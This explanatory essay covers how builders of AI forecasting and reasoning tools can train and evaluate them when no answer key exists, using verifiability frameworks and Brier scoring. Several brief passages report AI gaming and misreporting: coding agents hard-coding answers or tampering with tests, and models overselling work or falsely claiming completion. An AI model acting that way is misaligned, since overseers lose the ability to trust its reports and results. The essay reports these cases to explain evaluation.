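# Judging and improving AI tools when there is no answer key

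## What ground truth is and why an AI tool needs it

An epistemic tool is an AI system meant to help people work out what is true, for example by forecasting events, checking claims or assessing arguments. To improve it, its builder has to be able to tell which of two versions is better. On some tasks events show her this, but on others she has only her own or other people's opinions to go by.

One AI tool forecasts next month's inflation figure. Another reads a debate in which people use "autonomy" to mean different things and proposes a clearer definition. If version 1 of the inflation tool forecast 2.9%, version 2 forecast 3.1%, and the national statistics office then published 3.2%, version 2 came closer. Version 2 may have been lucky that month, but the tool's builder can repeat the comparison every month, and her opinion of either version won't affect the result.

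Suppose version 1 of the definition tool defines a person as autonomous if she acts on desires that she endorses on reflection. Version 2 adds that she must still endorse them once she knows how she acquired them. The added condition handles some awkward cases, such as the contented victim of indoctrination, but it makes the definition longer and harder to apply. The builder can ask philosophers or another AI model whether the new definition is clearer, but she will get only opinions and will never have an official answer to check them against.

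### The basic terms

Ground truth is the correct answer to a task, established independently of the tool and of the opinion of whoever judges it. For the forecasting tool, it is the published inflation figure. Statistics offices sometimes revise their figures, so a careful builder decides in advance which release counts. The definition tool has no ground truth. Machine-learning practitioners often use the term more loosely, for whatever verdicts a dataset contains. A spam filter's "ground truth", for example, may just be users' choices about which messages to mark as spam. By that usage, a file of philosophers' ratings would count as ground truth for "autonomy", and the term would no longer distinguish the two tools.

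A signal is any information that separates better outputs from worse ones and that a builder can use to train, select or evaluate a tool. Both ground truth and people can supply signals. A label is a person's verdict on an output, which can be a score, a category such as "circular", or a choice between two outputs. A demonstration is an example of a person doing the task, for a model to imitate, such as an economist's worked forecast or a philosopher's attempt to define autonomy. Builders of both tools can collect labels and demonstrations. An economist who rates a forecast's reasoning in March will learn in April whether the forecast was accurate, but a philosopher who prefers version 2 of the definition will have no later result to check that preference against.

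A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality that matters. For the inflation tool, a builder in a hurry might use the distance between its forecast and the average of professional forecasters, which she can compute before the official figure comes out. For the definition tool, she might count the readers who say the definition helped them. A tool can score well on a proxy without having the quality it stands for. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, notes that it is easier to measure whether an AI system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

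### Three uses of a signal

A builder can use a signal to train a model, to choose between outputs or designs, and to evaluate the result. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outputs which score well become more likely. Selection picks the best of several existing options without changing the model. The options might be twenty candidate answers, or five designs that differ in their instructions or in the sources they search. Evaluation measures how good the finished tool is, for the builder or for someone deciding whether to rely on it.

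In software, tests can be used to train an AI system, to choose among its outputs, and to grade it. A test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks that it behaves as it should. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to program, uses test results as the reward in training. It cites an earlier system, CodeT, that uses them to pick one program out of several candidates. Benchmarks for programming systems also use tests to grade the result.

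Training an AI tool takes far more scored cases than evaluating it. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a modest training run with 108 rounds of 128 attempts each. Every one of those nearly 14,000 attempts needed a score. An inflation tool, by contrast, gets only twelve official figures a year from each country that publishes monthly. The cases used for evaluation should have played no part in training or selection, since a high score on familiar material may show only that the tool fits that material. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen can easily set aside new coding tasks for this.

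Mehta and colleagues compared every training task with the six benchmarks they later used to test the model, and found no overlap. Another problem arises with the definition tool if the same philosopher provides both the training labels and the evaluation grades. The tool will learn any mistake in her idea of clarity, and her grading will miss it.

### Four ways to train a model

Most current epistemic tools are built on a large language model, whose parameters start out random. In pretraining, developers use enormous quantities of text to train the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The text serves as its own answer key, so nobody has to label anything, but this key records what somebody wrote next, whether or not it was true. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the resulting base model is generally not yet fit for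 specific applications, and a further stage, post-training, adapts it. Outsiders can study the steps in between for *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model whose release includes the data used along the way as well as the final model.

The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. Developers collect pairs of a request and a good response, and train the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper that documents one such procedure, says its purpose is to teach a model to follow instructions and produce well-formed responses. For the definition tool, the pairs might match muddled debates with the distinctions philosophers drew to clarify them. The method assumes that those distinctions were good and trains the model to produce similar ones.

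Learning from human preferences needs only people who can compare answers, which is often easier than writing them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations. The model then generates several responses to each request, people rank or compare them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from a reference version of itself. In an early success for the method, people preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) on instruction-following tasks to those of much larger base models that had only a prompt to guide them. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains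 directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods train the model on what a particular group of people liked, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow pool of labellers among the limitations of the original work.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers replaces the reward model with a program. The model makes several attempts at a task, the program scores each one, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The program may compare each attempt with a known answer, as in school mathematics, or run a set of software tests. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and this kind of reinforcement learning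 teaches judgement as scored by a program. Such a program would take only a few lines for the inflation tool, but nobody knows how to write one for "autonomy".

### What plentiful checks make possible

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. They show how far a technology can advance when there are many good ways to check its work. Software is unusually easy to check. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can work in an isolated copy of a project, version control shows exactly what the agent changed, tests specify part of what the code should do, and people can often undo a failed change.

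*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) defines a verifiable task as a precise description, a working copy of the software, and a set of tests that determine whether a solution is correct. The team mined such tasks from changes that programmers made to real projects. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after the change. Others pass both before and after, which checks that the change didn't break anything that already worked. Getting an old project to run is the laborious part, so the team had AI agents do it, with a second agent to confirm that the tests ran and gave the same results each time. Improvements to this system raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced more than 100,000 checkable environments in 12 programming languages. Nothing comparable exists for conceptual clarity, and it is hard to imagine what material such tasks could be mined from.

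The simplest way to turn tests into a reward is all or nothing. The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, gave their coding agent 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, with no AI judge involved. Mehta and colleagues used a finer measure:

*reward = (share of the requested checks that pass) × (1 if all existing behaviour still works, otherwise 0)*

An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks one of 100 things that used to work earns nothing. The partial credit matters because the model learns only from differences between attempts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it would learn nothing from eight attempts that all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of this is *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43% when *q* is 0.1 and 66% when *q* is 0.05. The model would therefore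 often learn nothing from the tasks it most needs to learn.

The researchers used this reward to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model, on only 1,700 tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, the model went from solving 31.0% of tasks to 43.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, it went from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where a task can take hours and nothing in the training data was of similar length, it solved 5 of 20 tasks instead of 1. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small. The researchers also read pairs of attempts from before and after training. They concluded that the model had gained little new knowledge of programming but had learned to complete tasks by implementing every requirement and testing its work against the request instead of its own code.

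Tests are still only a close proxy for working software. CodeMidas cites studies in which larger sets of tests exposed faulty programs that the original sets had let through. The KwaiKAT Team found that some of their agents' successful attempts relied on hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests. To remove such cases, the team separately scored how the agents had worked.

Progress looks different on tasks where no such check exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, of how long a task agents can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time human experts take to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's latest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains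 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A shortage of checkable answers would explain this pattern, though open-ended tasks may be harder for other reasons too.

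### Forethought's argument

Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that computing power, public trust and ground truth are likely to become more important constraints on epistemic tools once AI systems do much of the research and development. Its argument about ground truth rests on four premises.

A builder who wants to make an epistemic tool good needs "some signal for what 'good' means". Forethought attributes part of coding agents' success to their excellent access to ground truth about what works. Among epistemic tools, it regards forecasting as relatively straightforward because builders can measure accuracy. It regards conceptual clarification as hard, since the builder has to tell whether a distinction really clarifies something or just feels satisfying.

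Forethought thinks most tools can probably still reach a certain degree of usefulness without solving this problem, by "piggybacking on base models making generally sensible judgements". (By "base models" it seems to mean the general-purpose models underneath a tool, not models that have only been pretrained.) A builder who asks such a model to clarify "autonomy" will often get a usable answer. The model can detect that a definition is circular, or that it classifies a sleepwalker as autonomous, without the builder having to collect any labels.

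On this view, the lack of a signal becomes a problem when someone tries to make a tool very good. Without a way to assess quality, Forethought writes, it "could be hard to push to objectively excellent levels". With this excellence premise, Forethought cautiously predicts difficulty, at a level the article does not specify. Whether the premise holds is a question for later, after a closer look at the available signals. Forethought adds that the result could be worse than a stall, because methods might produce a powerful tool but point it in a subtly wrong direction without anyone being able to detect the error.

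The last premise is that the basic solution, human judgement, becomes "disproportionately more expensive as R&D becomes more automated". People can supply labels and demonstrations for training, or developers can use their own judgement elsewhere, for instance in designing the scaffold (the arrangement of prompts, tools and steps around a model). Suppose a tool costs 100 units to develop, 10 of which pay for human labelling. If automation cuts the other 90 units to 9 and labelling still costs 10, labelling rises from a tenth of the total to more than half. Human judgement also takes up a larger share of development time, because people do not read and compare arguments any faster when the engineering around them speeds up. Forethought therefore recommends that people start now to collect human judgements and record how researchers work.

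From these premises, Forethought expects automated development to improve forecasting tools without severe ground-truth problems, and it worries most about tools for conceptual research. It expects more difficulty with very long-range forecasts than their subject matter would suggest. Inflation in 2060 will have a definite value, but a builder who has to choose between two versions of her tool this year can't use it.

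## How to tell whether a task gives a usable signal

Few epistemic tasks are as clear-cut as forecasting inflation or defining autonomy. A tool that summarises medical evidence may misreport a trial's result, an error anyone can catch by opening the paper. It may also give a weak trial too much weight, and critics would have to argue that the weighting is wrong. Before collecting any data, a builder can ask six questions about the task to find out what signal it offers. The order matters because there is no point in estimating the resources needed for a check that nobody knows how to carry out.

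### Six questions

The first thing to check is whether any fact or accepted method settles the answer. A method is accepted if people who dislike its result still have to work with it, as economists do with the official inflation figure. Agreement among experts is a weaker sign. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. The idea was popular despite a lack of evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

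If an answer exists, the builder needs to know when she will get it. The coding run that Mehta and colleagues describe had 108 rounds of training, and each round needed scores before the next could begin. If every round had to wait for a new monthly statistic, the run would take nine years.

Checking work can take far less or far more effort than doing it. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check, whereas fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei also notes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, a marker can grade a competition problem at a glance, and with good tests, a programmer need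 not read the code line by line. The builder should therefore estimate the effort of preparing a check separately from the effort of each use.

Checks also vary in how noisy they are. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a system's score on a benchmark as

*s = q + ξ + ε/B*

where *q* is the system's true quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias, *ε* is random noise, and *B* measures how well the benchmark separates good systems from bad ones. If the builder averages many independent scores, the noise shrinks but the bias stays. A philosopher who is tired on Tuesday adds noise. A panel of philosophers who all overrate long answers adds bias, and a bigger panel of the same kind won't help.

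The noisier the ratings, the more of them an evaluator needs. Suppose expert ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, and version 2 of a tool is half a point better than version 1. For that difference to equal two standard errors, she needs 128 independent ratings of each version. At half an hour per rating, the 256 ratings take 128 hours of expert time. Detecting a gain of a quarter of a point takes four times as many. Suitable experts may also be hard to find. Esposito and Zhang argue that as models improve, easy test questions stop distinguishing between them, and only scarce and expensive experts can write questions hard enough to do so. A thousand forecasts about one election also provide much less evidence than a thousand about unrelated events, because their outcomes are not independent.

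The last question is whether a tool can score well without being right. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on harder tasks that a program can't easily check. Before training, a builder can test the check by writing deliberately bad outputs designed to score well. If a panel prefers a confident summary that includes an invented trial, its preferences are not a reliable guide to accuracy.

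Nine tasks give roughly these answers:

| Task | What settles it | When | Cost of one check | Noise | Checks available | How a wrong output can score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program | Seconds or minutes | Almost nothing once someone has formalised the statement | None | As many as there are formal statements | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
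| Code with tests | Test results | Seconds to hours | Little once the tests exist | Low | Hundreds of thousands | Hard-coded answers, or faults that no test covers |
| One-month forecast | The event | A month | Little | High for any one question | Thousands a year | Luck |
| Thirty-year forecast | The event | Thirty years | Little, after the wait | High for any one question | None in time | Judges reward a plausible story |
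| Checking a factual claim | Records, documents, measurements | Minutes to days | Minutes to hours of a researcher's time | Low for dates and figures, higher for vague claims | Thousands | It cites a real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Summarising evidence | The sources, for accuracy; nothing agreed, for emphasis | Hours | Hours of expert reading | Moderate | Hundreds | Every sentence is true but the selection misleads |
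| Ranking research proposals | Results, but only for projects that someone carries out | Years | The cost of the research | High | Few | It favours fashionable topics |
| Rating an argument | Logic, for validity; nothing agreed, for overall strength | Soon for validity, perhaps never for strength | Up to an hour of expert time | High | Hundreds | Fluent prose, or a conclusion the judges already hold |
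| Clarifying a concept | Nothing agreed | Perhaps never | Up to an hour of expert time | High | Hundreds of opinions | The distinction feels satisfying but does no work |

Several rows combine two tasks under one name. Asking separately about a summary's accuracy and its emphasis will give a builder a clearer signal than asking whether the summary is "good".

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

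One of several shorter classifications that researchers have proposed divides tasks into crisp and fuzzy. Jan Leike used it in a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues adopt it but treat it as a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

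These definitions combine whether anyone can state the criteria with whether people agree on the verdict, and a task can meet one condition without the other. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph shows a bus, yet almost everyone can tell. Bowkis and colleagues therefore class recognising a bus as fuzzy but easy to supervise. Someone who wants a good bus detector can get one by asking people to label pictures.

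They use the term "hard-to-supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding judges or averaging more carefully can reduce noise on such tasks, but it doesn't correct the systematic error. They focus on research into whether advanced AI systems are safe, where a reviewer may have to decide how far an experiment on a small model bears on a larger one. Among epistemic tasks, rating arguments plausibly qualifies, since people tend to rate arguments more favourably when they already agree with the conclusion. Clarifying a concept may also qualify, but it's hard to be sure, because showing that human judgement is systematically wrong requires a better standard to compare it with, and conceptual work rarely has one.

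A task can also be hard to supervise at one time and easier later. Bowkis and colleagues credit the progress of physics to iteration, in which scientists proposed hypotheses, built on them, found them wrong and revised them. They argue that this works less well in psychology because hypotheses there are harder to verify with confidence. Physicists wrongly believed in the aether for decades, but someone could eventually run an experiment to test it.

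### Wei's rule

Wei's distinction, unlike Leike's, concerns how easily developers can train a model rather than how people judge outputs. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task's solutions are to check. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He uses "verifiable" to mean five things: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict correlates closely with quality, and the checker can rank solutions by quality.

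Most of these properties match the six questions, though ranking is new. A computer can instantly check a guess at a long random password, but even a million wrong guesses won't help improve the next one. Partial credit, such as Mehta and colleagues gave for passing some of the tests, avoids this problem. Wei's examples include AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and refines the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, where any valid arrangement has an exact score.

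Wei supports the rule by observing that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against the rule. It's better to read the rule as a useful rule of thumb than as a measured proportion, since nobody has quantified either side of it.

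### Carlsmith's ordering

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts domains by how people evaluate work in them. In "number go up" domains, the main question is whether some precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, what its results mean, and what to try next. They can still test their answers against new data or with formal methods, so Carlsmith includes mathematics here. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and thinking about the far future, people have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record in normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual research, where disagreements are widespread and persistent.

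He also sees the pattern within science. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and find progress harder. Economists often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit theories to whatever data exist.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated when somebody needs a verdict, not by the skill that went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A thirty-year forecast counts as conceptual research, even though it has a definite answer, because nobody can see that answer in time. The same forecast is awkward to place on Leike's spectrum because its criteria for success are clear, but nobody can yet verify whether it meets them.

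In mathematics, a proof-checking program can certify that a theorem follows from its axioms, but whether the theorem is worth proving is a matter of judgement. If a builder rewarded a tool only for certified theorems, it could collect unlimited reward by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. Doing mathematics is therefore a crisp task when somebody else chooses the problems, but it becomes partly fuzzy when the tool chooses them.

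### Taking a policy report apart

The classifications are most useful when a builder applies them to the parts of a job. Suppose a city council asks an AI tool whether to charge drivers for entering the centre, and the tool writes a ten-page report that recommends a flat daily fee.

Much of the report can be checked. A program can confirm that every cited study exists and that each quotation appears in it. A research assistant can compare the figures with their sources in an afternoon. If the report projects revenue from traffic counts, an analyst can rerun the calculation and may find that the tool included charges for residents whom the policy exempts.

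Other parts have answers that come late or only under some conditions. The report might forecast that traffic will fall by 15% within a year of the fee's introduction. The council can check that forecast only if it adopts the fee, so a builder who scores only the resolved forecasts will be learning from the cities that took the tool's advice.

The review of earlier schemes lies in between. A librarian can search independently for studies that the report missed, and two economists can debate whether a fall in traffic elsewhere came from the fee or from a new metro line. Economists have standard methods for such questions, but they often disagree about whether a particular study met those methods' assumptions.

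The report also claims that a flat fee is fair because everybody pays the same. A critic will reply that the fee takes a larger share of a cleaner's income than of a banker's. No record or experiment will determine which notion of fairness the council should use, though a critic can show by argument that the report switched between two of them. The final recommendation depends on how much weight to give to fairness, revenue, air quality and drivers' convenience.

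Splitting the job this way lets the builder train on the checkable parts and save her expert judges for the rest. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they warn that recombining the parts also takes judgement. Suppose the report cites five studies, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 5 if they all used the same faulty traffic sensors, and confirming every citation would not show which case applies.

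If a builder rewards only the checkable parts, the tool can also learn to neglect the others. It might earn a perfect score with sixty accurate figures and a careless paragraph on fairness. To judge that paragraph, the council may have to consider where the report came from as well as its content. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and gives the example of a reader who trusts a string theory textbook because of its authors' reputation and its peer review. The council could check how the tool's past recommendations turned out, if anyone recorded the results.

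### Evidence that ability follows the signal

If the signal matters as much as Wei and Forethought suppose, AI systems should be better at tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports this. Where progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and optimising code, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from AI companies about how they use agents internally. But the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, and outwitting an opponent might be hard for AI systems even if a program could score their attempts perfectly.

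Checks that are easy to run can help an agent during a task as well as in training. In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one commenter notes that someone with only a few days could still make progress on a huge project to rebuild a program. She could pick one failing test, check the original program to see what should happen, fix that behaviour, and run the other tests to make sure nothing else broke. The commenter expects that a large team working this way would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and sees roughly that pattern in AI systems' work.

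Research taste is the ability to choose good problems and experiments. One benchmark, TASTE, scores it against experts' preferences, but part of it can also be graded by results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this with eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip, and a program scores the final product on data that the system hasn't seen.

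The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best attempt on each problem as the baseline. Their main measure is a multiplier showing how much less computing time a system needs than the expert to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months and did not show the same acceleration.

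A skill that people usually assess by reputation turned out to be measurable, and models are now very good at it. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to verify, and they don't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Experiments on a single chip with a fast, low-noise score are also very different from deciding which of forty grant proposals to fund.

In a smaller experiment on four of the problems, they hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Since the models were unchanged, these drops measure how much they gain from having a check while they work, though with only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. Without the scoring method, both models built their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often used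 public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested this and related explanations on METR's own tasks. An AI model graded each task on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its score. These features mostly didn't predict when four leading models did better or worse than the length of the task would suggest. The three features that had looked most promising in advance all had small effects, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

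This is evidence against any simple formula, but only weak evidence against the broader claim. METR's tasks in that set are all software tasks that a program can grade, so the comparison was between easy checks and slightly harder ones. *Benchmarking real work* similarly says that benchmarks tend to overstate what models can do elsewhere, because benchmark designers favour tasks on which an agent can measure its progress step by step. Its evidence that models do worse when people grade the work by hand is anecdotal.

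According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a task may look unverifiable today as much because of the limits of current models as because of the task itself. If a future model could reliably spot a bad definition of autonomy, people might consider conceptual clarification fairly easy to verify. A builder would still have to show that the model was reliable.

### Will fields without fast feedback lag behind?

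Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks AI is already speeding up fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as mathematics and coding, while helping much less with philosophy, long-range strategy and even economics. He thinks this is because current models need far more data than people do to learn, and only some fields can supply it. For example, he doesn't think he could trust an AI system to tell him whether the conclusions of a paper in an unfamiliar field are reasonable, and he sees little improvement. He adds that manipulating people is another skill with fast feedback, so AI could quickly get better at producing plausible-sounding arguments while philosophy still lacks a usable signal.

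Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because his category of conceptual research is defined by how people evaluate the work. A model trained to do good physics will have to invent and refine concepts, and experiments can show whether those concepts help. That skill might carry over to questions that no experiment settles. He also points out that companies want AI systems that can design products, plan business strategies and find new approaches to curing cancer. All of these need good evaluation of fuzzy work, so companies have a financial incentive to solve the problem. If Wittgenstein was right that philosophy's job is to clarify language, the incentive is even more direct, since people already pay for AI tools that criticise and clarify their prose.

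In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith suggests that sufficiently advanced AI systems will probably become capable of good philosophy by default. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in a way people would endorse on reflection. Some philosophy, especially ethics, may depend on contingent facts about human psychology, in which case an AI's skill at physics would be a poor guide to how well it does that kind of philosophy. He also allows that commercial solutions to the evaluation problem might come too late to help with the research he cares about most.

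Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skill will transfer so easily. They think models' good writing is better explained by training on human feedback, or on models' criticism of their own work, than by transfer from checkable tasks, because people can judge writing fairly reliably. If so, good writing is little reason to expect good judgement on questions where human feedback is systematically wrong. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment, because measuring how well training on physics transfers to philosophy requires someone who can grade the philosophy.

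## Scoring a forecasting tool against what happened

Short-range forecasting gives clearer feedback than any other epistemic task, because the builder can soon compare each forecast with what happened. But it can take hundreds of questions to tell a very good forecaster from a slightly better one. Researchers still disagree about whether the best AI tools have caught up with the best human forecasters.

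### The Brier score

Most forecasting benchmarks ask yes-or-no questions and accept a probability as the answer. The usual grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

*Brier score = (p − o)²*

The builder averages this over all the questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a tool that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a tool makes five forecasts about a country's economy and politics:

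| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will inflation exceed 3%? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will the central bank hold interest rates? | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Will unemployment rise? | 40% | No | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| Will the finance minister resign? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Will the largest union call a strike? | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

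The scores add up to 1.11, so the average is 0.222. That is only a little better than answering 50% every time, even though four of the five forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The confident miss about the strike accounts for 73% of the total.

Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the tool's best estimate is *q* but it reports *p*. By its own estimate, the event will happen with probability *q*, for a score of (1 − *p*)², and will not happen with probability 1 − *q*, for a score of *p*². Its expected score is therefore

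*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The last term doesn't depend on what the tool reports. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the tool's expected score is best only when it reports its actual estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. If the tool's estimate is 70%, its expected score is 0.21 when it reports 70%, and 0.25 when it reports 90% or 50%.

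Scoring a forecast by its distance from the outcome can reward a tool for reporting a probability other than its own estimate. If the tool's estimate is *q* and it reports *p*, the expected distance is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, or *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which falls as *p* rises whenever *q* is above one half. A tool whose estimate is 70% would do best by reporting 100%, so training it on distance would teach it to exaggerate.

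### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, when it gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without it.

Three people forecast rain in a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100. Ann says 30% every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. He is calibrated too, and he can tell wetter days from drier ones. Cara gives the same forecasts as Ben, except that she says 90% on the days he says 60%, so she is overconfident. Ann scores 0.21, Ben 0.15 and Cara 0.186, where lower is better. Cara still beats Ann because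 she can tell wetter days from drier ones.

The average Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

*Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination*

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everyone. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. It is 0.036 for Cara and zero for the others. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the rain frequency in each group of days and the overall frequency. It is zero for Ann and 0.06 for both Ben and Cara.

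Cara's fault is much easier to repair than Ann's. A builder with enough of Cara's past forecasts can replace every 90% with 60%. Platt scaling, a common version of this repair, fits a smooth correction with two adjustable numbers to questions that have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, describes a system whose Brier score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, on 177 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. That beat the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd. The researcher Danny Halawi also found informally that the result didn't hold on other questions.

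Good calibration overall can hide bias on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A builder whose users care about one subject should check calibration on that subject separately.

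### How many questions it takes

Scores vary far more from question to question than from tool to tool. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran 12 configurations of an AI forecaster on 400 questions, five times each. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations for 2.7%. A tool that gets easier questions can therefore look much better than it is. The remedy is to give two tools the same questions and analyse the difference between their scores on each one.

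Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, and one tool's true average is 0.01 better than the other's. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.15/√*n*. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors, and a gap of 0.01 reaches it when

*n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860*

Halving the gap to 0.005 quadruples the number of questions needed, to about 3,460. With a true gap of 0.01 and 860 questions, the measured gap will still fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. The builder needs about 1,760 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

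The standard deviation is an assumption, and the number of questions needed grows with its square. Forecasters who think alike differ less on each question, so fewer questions are needed to tell them apart. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the scores of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, with those of market prices on 57 questions. Its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065, which would cut the number of questions needed from 860 to about 160.

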